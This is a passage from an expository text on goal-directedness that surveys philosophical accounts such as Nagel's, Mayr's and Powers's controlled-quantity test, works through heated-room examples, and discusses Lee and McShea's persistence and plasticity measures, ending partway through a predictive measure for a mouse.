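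Perhaps the disturbance has to be independent of the restoring force. Nagel excluded the pendulum because the two are not independent there. But Woodfield objected that they are not independent in a working goal-directed system either, because such a system matches its response to the disturbance. Nagel replied in 1977 that we should set aside any balance that the system itself brings about. His example was the governor that James Watt added to the steam engine in 1788. Two metal balls spin on a shaft that the engine drives. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and partly close the steam valve, and when it slows down, they drop and let in more steam. If an engineer disconnects the governor, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the balls, so the arrangement of the parts is what linked them.

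Bedau answers that the same is true of the marble. If the bowl shatters or loses its sides, nothing pushes the marble back, so that balance also depended on how someone had arranged the parts. This is a good objection to the condition as Nagel worded it.

The philosopher Robert Van Gulick proposes another condition, that the link between disturbance and response must not be simple and direct. To test this, Bedau imagines a pendulum with a rubber band and a steel bob, hung from a balloon and coupled to a second pendulum. He adds an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, and makes the temperature depend on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The causes are now very indirect, but the apparatus is no more goal-directed than before.

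These examples damage the independence condition more than the rest of Nagel's account. The rubber band changes length and the traffic comes and goes, but neither responds to a disturbance of the pendulum. If a steady wind pushes the bob aside, the vehicles do not bring it back. Nagel also required that a change in one part make up for a change elsewhere. Bedau thinks no condition of this kind will succeed, because complicated systems without goals can meet it too. He concludes that what the marble lacks is any benefit from its behaviour.

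### Mayr's programs

In 1974 Mayr distinguished regulation from settling by what controls the process. He used "teleomatic" for processes that reach an end state because of physical law, as a dropped stone reaches the ground, and reserved "teleonomic" for processes controlled by a program.

Okasha explains the idea from Mayr's later restatement. In an organism, the program is a set of instructions that natural selection has built up, mainly in DNA. It encodes the goal and exists before the process starts, so nothing has to act backwards in time. Mayr called programs with fixed instructions closed and those that learning can modify open. He agreed that negative feedback often helps a process reach its end point, but thought that it only improves the precision. In his view, the process is goal-directed because a program starts and guides it.

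Mayr's requirement of a program excludes the marble, which has no instructions to follow. But Nagel objected that the knee-jerk reflex is programmed and still lacks the persistence that goal-directed behaviour should have. Mayr also wanted to include clocks, which Rosenblueth and colleagues had left out, and Nagel argued that a consistent ban on automatic processes would exclude them. Suppes adds that Nagel found the difference between open and closed programs clear as an idea but very hard to apply.

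Nagel's main objection to Mayr was that we can't see programs. We judge that a salmon is heading for its native stream by watching it, so the judgement must rest on something else. Okasha replies that this confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how we find out that it is. The reply seems right as a defence of Mayr, but it helps less if we want to define a target state by behaviour alone, because a hidden program could then explain the salmon's return but could not be part of the definition. Mayr would also have to say what a program is without mentioning what it achieves, or the curve of a bowl might count as an instruction for a ball to roll to the bottom.

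### A heated room

The difference between settling and regulating is easier to see in a case where we can calculate everything. The air outside a room is at 5 degrees, and the room loses 0.2 kW of heat for every degree it is warmer than that. A heater without a thermostat supplies a fixed 3 kW. The room settles at 20 degrees, because at 15 degrees above the outside air it loses as much heat as it receives.

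If someone opens a window for a few minutes and the room drops to 18 degrees, it loses only 2.6 kW but still receives 3 kW, so it warms back up to 20. If a crowd of visitors heats the room to 22, it loses 3.4 kW, so it cools back to 20 after they leave. If we judge only by whether the room returns to the same temperature after being disturbed, 20 degrees is a target state, even though nothing in the room adjusts the heating in response to the temperature.

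Suppose we replace the heater with one that supplies 3 + 1.8(20 − T) kW, where T is the room's temperature. At 20 degrees it supplies 3 kW, as before. At 18 degrees it supplies 6.6 kW, so the room gains 4 kW more than it loses. With the fixed heater, the net gain at 18 degrees was only 0.4 kW, so the room now recovers ten times as fast.

The speed might seem to show that this heater responds to the temperature, but it does not. If C is the heat needed to warm the room by one degree, the equations are

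fixed heater: C dT/dt = 0.2(20 − T)

responsive heater: C dT/dt = 2(20 − T)

Dividing C by ten in the first equation has the same effect on the temperature as changing the heater. A lighter room with a fixed heater would therefore recover along the same curve as a heavier room with a responsive heater. An observer with only a thermometer could not tell the two rooms apart, however many times they were chilled.

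A change in the weather shows the difference between the two rooms. When the temperature outside falls to −5, the room with the fixed heater cools to 10, which is again 15 degrees warmer than outside, and stays there. The room with the responsive heater cools only to 19. At that temperature it loses 0.2 × 24, or 4.8 kW, and the heater supplies 3 + 1.8, which is also 4.8. The room cannot get back to 20, because it would need 5 kW to stay there and the heater would supply only 3. The heater supplies extra heat only while the room is below 20, so some error has to remain.

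A heater that also adds up past error can remove the last degree. Suppose it follows the same formula but supplies one more kilowatt for every degree-hour of shortfall so far, where a degree-hour is one degree too cold for one hour. While the room is below 20, the total keeps growing, and so does the extra supply. The room can settle only when the error is zero. By then the total has reached two degree-hours, and the extra 2 kW brings the supply to the 5 kW the room needs.

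In Nagel's terms, the fall in the outside temperature is the primary change and the rise in the heater's output is the compensating one. The fixed heater's output doesn't rise, and the room stops cooling only because a colder room loses less heat. All three rooms return to 20 degrees after a window has been open, but they differ in whether 20 degrees is still the target in colder weather.

The change can also be inside the system. *The Engineering of Purpose* recounts how Harold Black, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, worked out in 1927 how to use negative feedback in amplifiers for undersea telephone cables. The amplifiers' vacuum tubes would weaken each year, and nobody could service them on the ocean floor for perhaps twenty years. Black gave the amplifiers far more amplification than they needed and used feedback to cancel most of it. For example, an amplifier that multiplies a signal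 by 10,000 and subtracts a hundredth of its output from its input has an overall amplification of 10,000/(1 + 100), or about 99. If the tubes lose half their strength, the overall amplification falls only to 5,000/(1 + 50), or about 98.

### Is this still a test of behaviour?

An observer with two thermometers, one indoors and one outdoors, can run the weather test without knowing what kind of heater the room has. With the fixed heater, the indoor temperature falls by as much as the outdoor temperature. With the responsive heater it falls by a tenth as much, and with the heater that adds up past error it eventually returns to its original level. So far the test is purely behavioural, as Rosenblueth and colleagues wanted.

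The thermometers are not enough to decide every case. In a steady wind the marble comes to rest a little way up the side, and in a steep, narrow bowl it hardly moves at all. The temperature of the room with the responsive heater behaves much the same way, shifting slightly and staying there. To tell the two apart, the observer has to look beyond the target variable. The heater's output rises from 3 kW to 4.8 kW when the weather turns cold, and if someone jams it at 3 kW, the room drops to 10 degrees. The bowl keeps the same shape throughout, so there is no compensating change to prevent. Nagel can also use this difference to answer the case of the shattered bowl, because smashing a part that never changed is different from stopping a part that was changing in response.

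We can still call the jamming test behavioural if we treat the heater as an object in its own right, with the room's temperature as its input and heat as its output. But the observer needs some idea of how the room works to choose the heater rather than the curtains. Woodfield divided theories of goal-directedness into those that identify it by its outward form alone and those that also refer to processes inside the system. The jamming test falls between the two, because it records only outward behaviour but requires the observer to pick out a part of the system.

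Even with this addition, the test lets in some things that Mayr and Nagel wanted to exclude. One example is a bucket of ice and water that is left outdoors and constantly stirred. The water stays at 0 degrees whether the air is at 5, when some of the ice melts, or at −5, when some of the water freezes. The amount of ice changes as heat flows in or out, so it acts as a running total, much as in the third heater. If someone takes out the ice on a warm day, the water soon warms up.

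Mayr could exclude the bucket because no program controls the melting, and Nagel could exclude it because a known law fixes the temperature at which ice and water can exist together. Both reasons depend on what is in the bucket, not just on how its temperature behaves. Some philosophers explain directedness by physical fields that surround a system, and they accept non-living cases. Anyone who wants a purely behavioural account must accept the bucket too, and say that it regulates its temperature until the ice or the water runs out, as the heater does until it runs out of oil.

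## Finding out which state is the target

When a heated room returns to 20 degrees after someone shuts a window, other states return too. The butter on the table softens again, the mercury in the thermometer climbs back to its old mark, and the air near the ceiling is again a little warmer than the air near the floor. Less specific states also return, since a room at 20 degrees is also above freezing. Because all these states return after the same disturbance, an observer who knows that the heating system regulates something cannot tell from the recovery which state it regulates.

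### A cat at a mouse-hole

The American philosopher Israel Scheffler raised two difficulties of this kind in 1959, and Braithwaite's account was among those he criticized. He called one the difficulty of multiple goals. In an example that Tugby takes from him, a cat crouches in front of a mouse-hole and nothing comes out. We would say that the cat is waiting for a mouse, and it would chase one if one appeared. But it would also go after a bowl of cream if someone put one down. Some possible chains of causes lead from the crouch to a mouse, and others lead to cream. If a goal is whatever a variety of such chains end in, the cream is as much the goal of the crouching as the mouse is.

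We can rule out the cream as the target by asking what the crouching depends on. If the scratching noises stop at this hole and start at another, the cat will probably move to the other hole, but moving the cream from one closed cupboard to another doesn't change where it crouches. The cat might still be waiting either for a mouse or for anything small that moves, and we would need something like a clockwork mouse to find out which.

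Scheffler's other difficulty is that the goal-object may be missing. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, give his examples of people searching for the Holy Grail or the philosopher's stone. Neither exists, so no signal from it can guide the search. This is a direct objection to Rosenblueth and colleagues, who required that signals from the goal guide purposeful behaviour at some time. The cat at an empty hole is a milder case, because mice exist but none is there.

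The obvious repair, dropping the requirement that the behaviour ever reach its goal, makes the difficulty of multiple goals worse. A cat that catches nothing has failed to catch a mouse, a bird and a vole, so we cannot tell from its failure which of them it was after.

In 1984 the philosopher Douglas Ehring raised a further objection to Nagel, based on goals that nobody could reach. As Lee and McShea explain, Nagel required a goal-directed system to be able to adjust its parts into a combination that achieves the goal. For some goals there is no such combination. People spent centuries trying to construct a square equal in area to a given circle with only ruler and compasses, and in 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that it cannot be done. On Nagel's account none of those people were directed at squaring the circle, because no adjustment of hand, compasses and paper would have succeeded.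 An experimenter can put a mouse in an empty hole and watch what the cat does, but no corresponding experiment is possible for squaring the circle.

### Disturbing the suspected variable

Multiple goals are a practical problem as well as a philosophical one. Richard Marken, in his foreword to Powers's *Living Control Systems*, points out that animals keep weaving webs and building dams in conditions that never repeat exactly, which they can do only by varying their actions. But they also produce many results they are not controlling, and an observer has to tell the two apart.

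William Powers's *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978) describes a method called the test for the controlled quantity. The observer guesses that a system is holding some variable steady, disturbs that variable, and works out how far it would move if nothing opposed the disturbance. If it moves about that far, the guess was wrong. If it moves much less, something is opposing the disturbance, and the observer has to check that this is the system's own action, for example by blocking the action and seeing whether the variable now drifts. The observer also has to check that the system can sense the variable, because Powers thought a system could control only what it senses. When a guess fails, the observer revises it and starts again.

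In his simplest experiment, a person held a pivoted stick and watched a short bar of light on a screen. The height of the bar was the sum of the stick's position and a number that a computer varied slowly and at random. The person had to keep the bar level with a row of dots for about a minute without seeing the random number. The bar typically strayed by about 2 per cent of its full range, and the movements of the stick were almost a mirror image of the random number.

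The correlation between stick and disturbance was normally above 0.99 in size, while that between stick and bar was normally below 0.1. An investigator looking for whatever best predicted the person's hand movements would therefore have ruled out the bar, which was the only thing the person was responding to. Good control keeps a variable almost still, so it has little variation to correlate with anything.

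Powers measured the opposition with a stability factor, S:

S = 1 − √(V_exp / V_obs)

V_obs is the observed variance of the suspected variable, a measure of how widely it spread around its average. V_exp is the variance it would have had if the stick and the disturbance had moved independently, which is the sum of the variances they contribute. S is zero if the variable spreads as widely as expected, positive if the action adds to the disturbance, and negative if the action opposes it. Suppose the stick and the disturbance contribute equal variances and have a correlation of −0.99. V_obs is then a hundredth of V_exp, so the square root of V_exp/V_obs is 10 and S is −9. In the experiments, S was typically between −4 and −9 for a bar that someone was controlling.

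The measure is most useful when there are several candidates. In a later experiment the screen showed four bars side by side, each with its own random disturbance. The stick moved bars 1 and 3 in one direction and bars 2 and 4 in the other. The person picked one bar and held it still. Only the chosen bar had a strongly negative S. For the others S was close to zero in ten-minute runs, although in short runs it could reach −1. The person lost control of the chosen bar when Powers covered it with a strip of cardboard, but covering the others had no effect.

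The person could also choose a less obvious target, such as keeping bars 1 and 4 level with each other while both moved up and down, or keeping three bars in a straight line. Powers counted 16 possible targets of these kinds. The stick moved only up and down, so the person could pursue only one of them at a time.

A wrong guess about the target can partly succeed. Suppose the person keeps bars 1 and 4 exactly level, and the disturbances to the two bars are independent, each with variance V. The stick then has to supply half the difference between the disturbances, and both bars follow the average of the disturbances, so the variance of bar 1 is V/2. Its expected variance is V from its own disturbance plus V/2 from the stick, which is three times its actual variance. S for bar 1 is therefore 1 − √3, or about −0.7, and an observer who tested nothing else might conclude that the person was trying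 to hold bar 1 still and doing it badly. The gap between bars 1 and 4 hardly varies, so its S is far more negative. The observer has to keep looking for the variable that the system holds steadiest, even after finding one that seems to resist disturbance.

Powers applied the same reasoning to animals that work for food. Suppose a rat gets one pellet for every ten presses of a lever, and presses 30 times and gets three pellets each minute. It could be maintaining a rate of pressing or a rate of feeding. If the experimenter then requires 20 presses per pellet, a rat that maintains its feeding must press 60 times a minute. If the requirement stays at ten but one free pellet a minute drops into the dish, the same rat should slow to 20 presses a minute, and with three free pellets it should stop. Powers cites observations that animals press faster when each pellet requires more presses, and that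 they stop when the free food matches what they had been earning. He acknowledges that on extreme schedules the effort itself would interfere.

### A lamp beside the thermostat

Finding the target depends on choosing the right disturbance. Suppose a thermostat adjusts a heater until its sensor is at 20 degrees, and the sensor is normally at the same temperature as the room. Opening a window won't show which temperature is the target, because both temperatures fall and recover together.

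Now someone puts a desk lamp next to the thermostat. The lamp warms the sensor by 3 degrees but barely warms the rest of the room. The sensor rises to 23, the heater cuts its output, and the room cools. The room settles at 17 degrees, where the sensor, still 3 degrees warmer, is back at 20.

Suppose a lamp warms the sensor of a thermostat in a room at 20 degrees. The heater cuts its output, and the room cools by 3 degrees while the sensor returns to its original temperature. The target is therefore the sensor's temperature, not the room's. If it were the room's, we would expect the system to hold the room at 20, and the lamp alone would barely have changed that. If someone jams the heater at its original output, the room stays at 20 and the sensor rises to 23, which confirms that the heater was cancelling the lamp's effect on the sensor.

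The person who installed the thermostat presumably wanted the room at 20 degrees, but that is a fact about the installer. Powers observes that engineers can make such a system useful only by ensuring that its input depends on the effect the user cares about and by shielding that input from everything else. Here, the lamp affected the input despite the shielding.

Animals can mislead an observer in the same way. Powers considers a bird whose eyes are fixed in its head. When an insect crosses in front of it, the bird turns its head by as much as the insect has moved, which keeps the insect's image in the same place on the retina. On his account, the bird controls the position of the image, but an observer might conclude that it is aiming to point its head at the insect. A prism would serve the same purpose as the lamp. If it shifted the image by ten degrees, the bird should end up with its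 head pointing ten degrees to one side of the insect.

### What no disturbance separates

The lamp changed our answer from the room's temperature to the sensor's, and another disturbance could change it again. Suppose the sensor is a strip of two metals that controls the heater by bending as it warms. If someone presses on the strip hard enough to bend it as much as 3 degrees of warming would, the heater cuts back until the strip has cooled to 17 degrees and regained its old shape. By the reasoning we applied to the lamp, the target is now the strip's shape, and the sensor's temperature merely accompanies it.

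These answers are compatible because a claim about a target state always applies to a particular range of disturbances. If the range includes only windows and weather, the room's temperature and the sensor's temperature are equally good candidates for the target. Adding lamps rules out the room's temperature, and adding fingers rules out the sensor's. Claims about states further inside the thermostat hold for more disturbances, which is a reason to prefer them, but they are less informative. "The strip returns to the shape at which the heater's output is steady" is true under almost any disturbance, but it would not help anyone who wanted to know how warm the house will be. The test does not determine how wide a range to consider.

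Disturbing a system can't always show which of two states is its target. The temperature of a gas and the average energy of its molecules' motion rise and fall together as a matter of physical law, so no experiment could show that a system was regulating one and not the other, and no prediction depends on the choice. The limitation matters more with people. Oedipus intended to marry Jocasta and would have been horrified at the idea of marrying his mother, but they were the same woman, so every obstacle he overcame brought him closer to doing both. An account of target states can't distinguish intending one from intending the other, because it leaves out how he thought of her.

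There is also no complete list of variables to try. The test can rule out a guess, but a guess that passes is only the best so far, because someone may later think of a variable that the system holds steadier. The same is true of most scientific hypotheses. When the system restores its target, it also restores looser states, such as being above freezing. An observer can exclude these by naming the narrowest range to which the system reliably returns.

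### When the target itself moves

A system's target can change. *The Engineering of Purpose* explains that adjusting the float's position on the link that connects it to the valve changes the level to which a toilet cistern refills. Powers asked people in his experiments to hold the bar at "some other position" of their own choosing, and they did it as accurately as before. He also asked them to keep it moving in a slow rhythm. When the disturbance began, the bar kept its rhythm on the screen while their hands moved irregularly. A target can therefore be a pattern over time, as long as the observer counts a stage of the pattern as part of the system's state.

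A new resting value does not prove that the target has moved. The room with the lamp rests at 17 degrees and even returns to 17 after someone opens a window. Turning the thermostat's dial down to 17 has the same effect on the room. To tell the two cases apart, the observer has to measure the temperature of the sensor, which is still 20 in the room with the lamp but 17 in the room where someone turned the dial.

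A patient with fever or heatstroke may have a body temperature of 40 degrees, but the two need different treatment because only fever raises the target. As a fever rises, the patient shivers, looks pale because less blood flows to the skin, and asks for blankets, all of which produce or conserve heat in a body that is already warmer than usual. Cooling the patient with wet towels makes the shivering worse, and the temperature tends to climb back. When the fever breaks, the patient sweats, although the room is no warmer. In heatstroke the target has stayed near 37, but the body has failed to get rid of heat fast enough. Cooling then helps the body return to its target, and the body does not heat itself back to 40. Aspirin and similar drugs bring down a fever by blocking production of prostaglandin, a chemical signal that raises the target. They do not help in heatstroke, because prostaglandin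 is not the cause.

It is less clear whether fever is like turning the dial or like adding a lamp. Prostaglandin is thought to act partly on nerve cells in the brain that respond to warmth, making them fire less than usual at a given temperature. If so, the cells behave as if the blood were cooler than it is, and the body heats up until their activity returns to normal. The target for body temperature has still moved, because the body now defends a higher value against both warming and cooling. But the target for the cells' activity may be unchanged.

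The most surprising moved targets are in planarian flatworms. A piece cut from the middle of a planarian normally grows a head at its front end and a tail at its back end. Michael Levin and his colleagues put such pieces for about two days in octanol, a chemical that closes the channels through which neighbouring cells exchange ions and small molecules. Some of the pieces grew a head at each end. The experimenters returned these worms to plain water and, weeks later, cut off both heads. The middle pieces grew two heads again, although the octanol was long gone and had not altered the worms' gene sequence. In later experiments, most treated pieces grew into normal-looking worms with one head and a tail. When the experimenters cut these worms in plain water, about a quarter of the new pieces grew two heads.

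The normal-looking worms show that an observer can't always infer a system's target from its present state. They had the same shape as untreated worms, and only cutting them showed that they would not reliably restore it. The experiments are also evidence against locating the target wholly in DNA, where Mayr placed most of an organism's program, because worms with the same genes restored different forms.

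One could also describe the worms without saying that a target moved. The octanol may have shifted the worm's cells from one stable pattern of electrical and chemical activity to another, as a push takes x from one basin to the other in the two-target equation. An observer who counts that pattern as part of the worm's state would call the treatment a displacement between two targets that were there all along, while an observer who records only heads and tails would say that the treatment changed the conditions and moved the target. Both descriptions predict two heads after the next cut.

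### Searching for what is not there

Powers's test needs something to disturb, so it does not by itself answer the objections about missing and impossible goals. One reply is that a target is a state of the system rather than an object outside it. A thermostat's heater responds to the gap between the sensor's temperature and 20 degrees, so it needs no signal from anything at 20 degrees. The gap exists even if a broken window keeps the sensor from ever reaching 20. Similarly, a bacterium in a dish without sugar can have a target state, such as a certain level of activity in its chemical sensors.

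This reply gives an odd result for the Grail. To describe the knight's target without mentioning the Grail, we would have to choose something like the state he would be in on finding it, perhaps relief at holding a cup he takes to be the right one. A good forgery would also put him in that state. His target would then be his own conviction rather than the cup, just as the thermostat's target was the sensor's temperature rather than the room's. That is right for the thermostat, which has no concern for the room itself. But a knight offered the choice between finding the Grail and being fooled would presumably choose to find it.

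Another reply treats the cat like the falcon in an empty field, by saying that the cat would catch a mouse if one came out. Tugby shows that this is hard to make exact. Suppose the cat's owner would arrive with salmon at the moment a mouse appeared. The cat would then turn to the salmon, so it is false that it would catch the mouse, even though it has been waiting for one. The philosopher C. B. Martin had constructed a similar case in which a wire is live, but a device would cut off its power the instant a conductor touched it, so no current would flow.

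David Lewis answered Martin's case by adding the condition that the thing keeps the relevant internal properties for long enough. For the cat, the question becomes what would happen if its appetite for mice did not change. But interference can also come from outside. Ehring described a bird of prey that regularly wounds its victims although its goal is to kill them, and Tugby suggests that unusual shadows might be throwing off its aim. The bird would go on wounding its victims however long it kept its internal properties. Woodfield considered a clause that excludes all obstacles. Tugby objects that nobody could list every obstacle, and that if an obstacle is anything that prevents the outcome, the claim becomes "it would happen unless something stopped it", which is true of everything.

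The definition of a target state avoids part of this trouble because it concerns a tendency over a stated range, not what would happen on one occasion. An observer can say in advance that the cat will go for a mouse from any of several positions and despite various barriers, and can leave salmon out of the range. The claim then has content, and the owner's arrival doesn't refute it, but it covers only the range the observer named. Ehring's bird remains a problem because, if no condition in the range leads to a kill, the definition makes wounding the target. Bedau objects more generally that malfunctioning systems would count as directed at the wrong goal.

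Tugby suggests instead that the order of explanation may be backwards. Perhaps directedness is a real property of the cat, and statements about what the cat would do are true because of it. We can explain what makes such statements true of a thermostat by describing the connections between its sensor and heater, without mentioning a goal, but nobody can yet give a detailed account of this kind for a cat.

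None of this identifies the target of someone trying to square the circle, because the attempt cannot succeed in any possible circumstance. On the most widely used theory of counterfactual conditionals, any statement about what would follow from an impossibility is true, so the person would also be directed at every other impossible result.

The remaining reply is to require an internal representation of the goal. The philosopher Frederick Adams argued in 1979 that feedback systems compare their input with a representation of the target and need no signal from the target itself. For a thermostat, the representation would be the position of the dial. Woodfield's 1976 book starts with people, who have a goal when they want something and believe their actions will help bring it about. He extended the idea to simpler systems by looking for internal states that resemble wanting and believing.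 Requiring a representation addresses both of Scheffler's problems, because a picture can be of a mouse and not of cream, and it can be of something that may not exist, such as the Grail. It also addresses Ehring's problem, since someone can think about squaring the circle without knowing that it is impossible.

Identifying the target as the state the system represents raises a different problem depending on what counts as a representation. If the dial represents 20 degrees because people can read it, the thermostat's goal depends on human interpreters, as Taylor suspected. If the dial represents 20 degrees because turning it there makes the system restore 20 degrees, the representation is genuine, but we had to find the target first to identify it, so it cannot settle which state is the target. If representing requires the ability to think of things that do not exist, most philosophers would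 take that ability as a sign of a mind, which thermostats and bacteria lack.

An account that doesn't appeal to minds can still keep part of Adams's view. Many regulating systems have a setting, a part whose condition determines which state the system restores, such as the dial or the position of the cistern's float. Powers inferred that people have something similar inside them, which he called a reference signal and was willing to call a purpose. An experimenter can look for a setting by altering one part at a time and checking whether the restored state changes, without deciding whether any part is a thought. But a setting only fixes a value for something the system already senses. No dial position would make a machine search for the Grail, and to describe the knight's search we have to know what he believes the Grail to be.

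## Measuring persistence and plasticity

Systems can differ in how strongly they are directed at their targets. A bacterium drifting up a sugar gradient and a dog running to its bowl both tend toward food, but the dog wanders far less on the way. Lee and McShea proposed one measure of persistence and one of plasticity for such cases, and tried them on bacteria and on a person. They deliberately chose systems that nearly everyone already calls goal-directed, and put off the question of what makes them so.

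### How the two measures work

To measure persistence, the observer divides a system's path into moves and counts how many bring it closer to the goal. If G of N moves do, the share of good moves is G/N. Something wandering at random would also make some good moves, so Lee and McShea subtract R, the share expected by chance, and divide by the largest possible gain over chance:

P = (G/N − R)/(1 − R)

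A system that always moves toward the goal has a P of 1, and one that moves at random has a P of about 0. On a line without walls, half of all random moves are good, so R is 0.5. If 52 of 100 moves are good, P is (0.52 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.04.

R depends on the surroundings. For example, suppose a counter moves one step at a time along the lines of a square grid. If the goal lies diagonally from it, two of its four possible moves bring it closer, and R is 0.5. If the goal is straight ahead, only one does, and R is 0.25. If the counter is in a corner and the goal is in the middle of the grid, both available moves bring it closer. R is then 1, and P is undefined because nothing could do better than chance. The observer therefore calculates P separately for each region where conditions are similar.

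Plasticity needed more rethinking. Earlier philosophers had asked whether a system can reach its goal from various starting points. But on a line or a flat surface, as Lee and McShea point out, even a random wanderer eventually reaches any given point if nothing stops it. They ask instead how much longer the path becomes as the starting distance increases. The observer plots path length against starting distance, fits a straight line and finds its slope, S. Plasticity is

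Q = 1/S

If a system heads straight for its goal, each extra centimetre of starting distance adds one centimetre to its path, so S and Q are both 1. If each extra centimetre adds four centimetres to the path, Q is 0.25. The benchmark is a perfect path because a random wanderer's path lengths vary too much to give a stable slope.

### Bacteria in a channel

The first demonstration used recordings of *E. coli* in a narrow channel. One end opened into a reservoir containing a chemical that attracts the bacteria, and the other into a reservoir without it, so the concentration rose steadily along the channel. *E. coli* swims straight for a while, tumbles, and sets off in a random new direction, but its straight runs last longer when the concentration is rising. Lee and McShea ignored sideways movement, dropped every track shorter than two seconds, and scored one move every half-second. They divided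 the 1,022-unit channel into eleven bands.

In most bands P was about 0.04. Between 500 and 600 units from the high-concentration end, for example, 13,748 of 26,303 moves (52.3 per cent) went up the gradient, which gives a P of 0.045. The excess is small but probably not due to chance, since it appears in nearly every band. The two end bands gave −0.01 and 0.16, which Lee and McShea attribute to their filter, because it tends to drop bacteria that soon swim out of view.

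The plasticity measurement used the bacteria that started up to 100 units short of an arbitrary finishing line at 300 units and reached it. The slope was 1.401, so Q was 0.714. With the line at 100 units, the slope was 1.994 and Q was 0.502.

These values are surprisingly high for bacteria with a persistence of 0.04. If every step were equally long, a bacterium that took 52 steps forward and 48 back would gain four steps in a hundred, travelling 25 units for each unit gained. Q would then be 0.04, the same as P. Real moves vary in length, but hardly enough to bring the slope down from 25 to 1.4.

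A likelier explanation is that the calculation included only bacteria that reached the line while the camera was following them. It would usually have excluded those that started far away and wandered, leaving the ones that happened to swim fairly straight. Lee and McShea acknowledge that short tracks were more likely to be included. They see no reason to expect a systematic error in the slope, but the arithmetic suggests there is a large one.

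### A finger on a warm plate

For the second demonstration, the experimenters drew a grid of 17 by 9 points on a metal plate and hid a heat source underneath. Once the heat had spread, a person placed one finger on the centre of the grid and moved it along the lines, one point at a time, until he found the source. He did this 40 times, with the source in a new place each time.

At distances of up to 12 units, P ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. Between one and two units from the source, for example, 89 of 136 moves were good, a share of 0.654, compared with 0.379 expected by chance. P was therefore (0.654 − 0.379)/(1 − 0.379), or 0.44. Beyond 12 units, there were too few moves to estimate P reliably. In the most distant band, the person made only two moves, both good, so P was 1.

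On average he first felt the heat about 3.9 units from the source. His persistence (P) was clearly higher within that distance, but it was also above zero farther away, where he usually felt nothing. Lee and McShea explain that he could see the edges of the plate and tended to turn back toward unexplored parts. So a positive P does not show that a system is responding to a signal from its goal.

The slope for plasticity was 5.673, so Q is 0.176, although the paper's discussion gives 0.181. The value is low partly because Lee and McShea measured the starting distance in a straight line but counted the path in grid steps, and the person could not move diagonally. A source three points across and four points up is five units away in a straight line but seven steps away along the grid, so even someone who knew exactly where it was would have a slope of 1.4. The best possible Q is between 0.71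 and 1, depending on the direction of the source.

P corrects for the grid through R, but Q does not. The grid explains only a little of the result, because even if every source had lain exactly on a diagonal, correcting Q would have raised it only to about 0.25. The rest of the extra path presumably arose because he searched parts of the plate where he could feel no heat.

The person scored higher than the bacteria on persistence and lower on plasticity, but Lee and McShea decline to rank them. Both scores depend on the surroundings as well as the organism, and the two sets of surroundings had almost nothing in common. They note that a person immersed in the bacteria's channel would be concerned with drowning rather than food. A fair comparison would need setups that engage each species' abilities in similar ways, which would be hard to design.

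The size of a move also affects P. Suppose we scored the bacteria once every 50 seconds instead of every half-second. Each move would then combine a hundred of the old ones, and the random turns would partly cancel while the small bias added up. If the half-second moves were independent, about 66 per cent of the longer moves would be good, and P would be about 0.3. The bacteria would seem about eight times as persistent, even though they swam in the same way. Comparisons are safer when only one thing changes, such as the steepness of the gradient or how tired the person is.

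### Degrees and components

Lee and McShea's first conclusion is that directedness comes in degrees, whereas most philosophers had treated it as either present or absent. One person, pursuing one goal, became more persistent as he came within range of the heat, which is better evidence for this than the intermediate scores. Those scores do not establish it on their own, because a quantity that comes in degrees can still have a threshold. Body temperature comes in degrees, for example, but a doctor can still say that a fever begins at a certain point. Lee and McShea leave open that someone may find such a threshold for P, or for P and Q together. Wherever we draw the line for calling something "goal-directed", a yes or no would miss differences of degree.

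Their second conclusion is that directedness has at least two partly independent components. They cite the bacteria's low P and high Q, and the reverse pattern in the person. This is weak evidence, given how the bacterial tracks were selected and how little of the plate was warm enough to feel. But the formulas show that P and Q can vary separately, because P counts moves regardless of their length.

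Suppose a walker takes 50 steps of three metres toward a goal and 50 steps of one metre away from it. P is 0, but the walker gains 100 metres by walking 200, so Q is 0.5. Another walker takes 90 one-metre steps toward the goal and 10 eight-metre steps away. P is 0.8, but this walker gains only 10 metres by walking 170, so Q is about 0.06.

Lee and McShea suggest another possible component, how steady a system's persistence is over time. Another is the size of the push that a system can recover from. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) describes Francis Heylighen's proposal that a system is goal-directed to the extent that perturbations do not push it out of its basin. This differs from both P and Q. In the two-target equation, x returns directly to 1 from anywhere above 0, so both scores are perfect even when a slightly larger push would send x to −1.

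### A perfect score for a marble

A marble released on the side of a bowl filled with syrup sinks to the bottom without overshooting. Every move is good and no part of the path is wasted, so P and Q are both 1. The marble therefore scores higher than the bacteria and the person, although it is the standard example of something that is not goal-directed. A high score, then, does not establish that a system is goal-directed. This does not refute Lee and McShea, who set no minimum score and do not offer their measures as a way of identifying goal-directed systems.

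The scores also cannot distinguish settling from regulation. Moves can be counted without disturbing the system, because Lee and McShea treat persistence as a tendency to move toward the goal from wherever the system is. This covers displacements but not changes in conditions, and they say the results mean nothing if conditions change much during a run. The room with the fixed heater and the one with the responsive heater would both score 1 on each measure while warming up after someone closed a window.

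Heylighen excludes the ball in the bowl by restricting goal-directedness to systems far from equilibrium, which need a continuing flow of energy. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* points out that this also excludes the mobile patterns in Lenia, a computer simulation of artificial life that has no explicit energy variable. Those patterns meet many of the usual criteria for goal-directedness. The paper leaves open whether the shape of a basin could be enough for a general measure.

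P and Q also require the observer to know where the goal is before counting any moves, and to have many runs by systems that respond alike. They do not cover avoidance. A rabbit fleeing a fox has no particular place to reach, so the observer has no goal from which to measure its distance.

### Predicting a mouse

Another approach is to measure how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it has a goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals and other mental states when doing so helps us predict behaviour in this way. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned his idea into a formula in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. Their main example is a mouse, though they had artificial intelligence in mind.

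The mouse has cheese on its left or its right, equally often, and can see which. It goes toward the cheese 80 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes that it moves at random gives each direction a probability of 0.5. An observer who supposes that it wants the cheese but is not fully reliable gives the cheese side a probability of 0.8. MacDermott and colleagues score each observer by the average logarithm of the probability given to what the mouse actually does:

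chance: ln 0.5 = −0.69

goal: 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50

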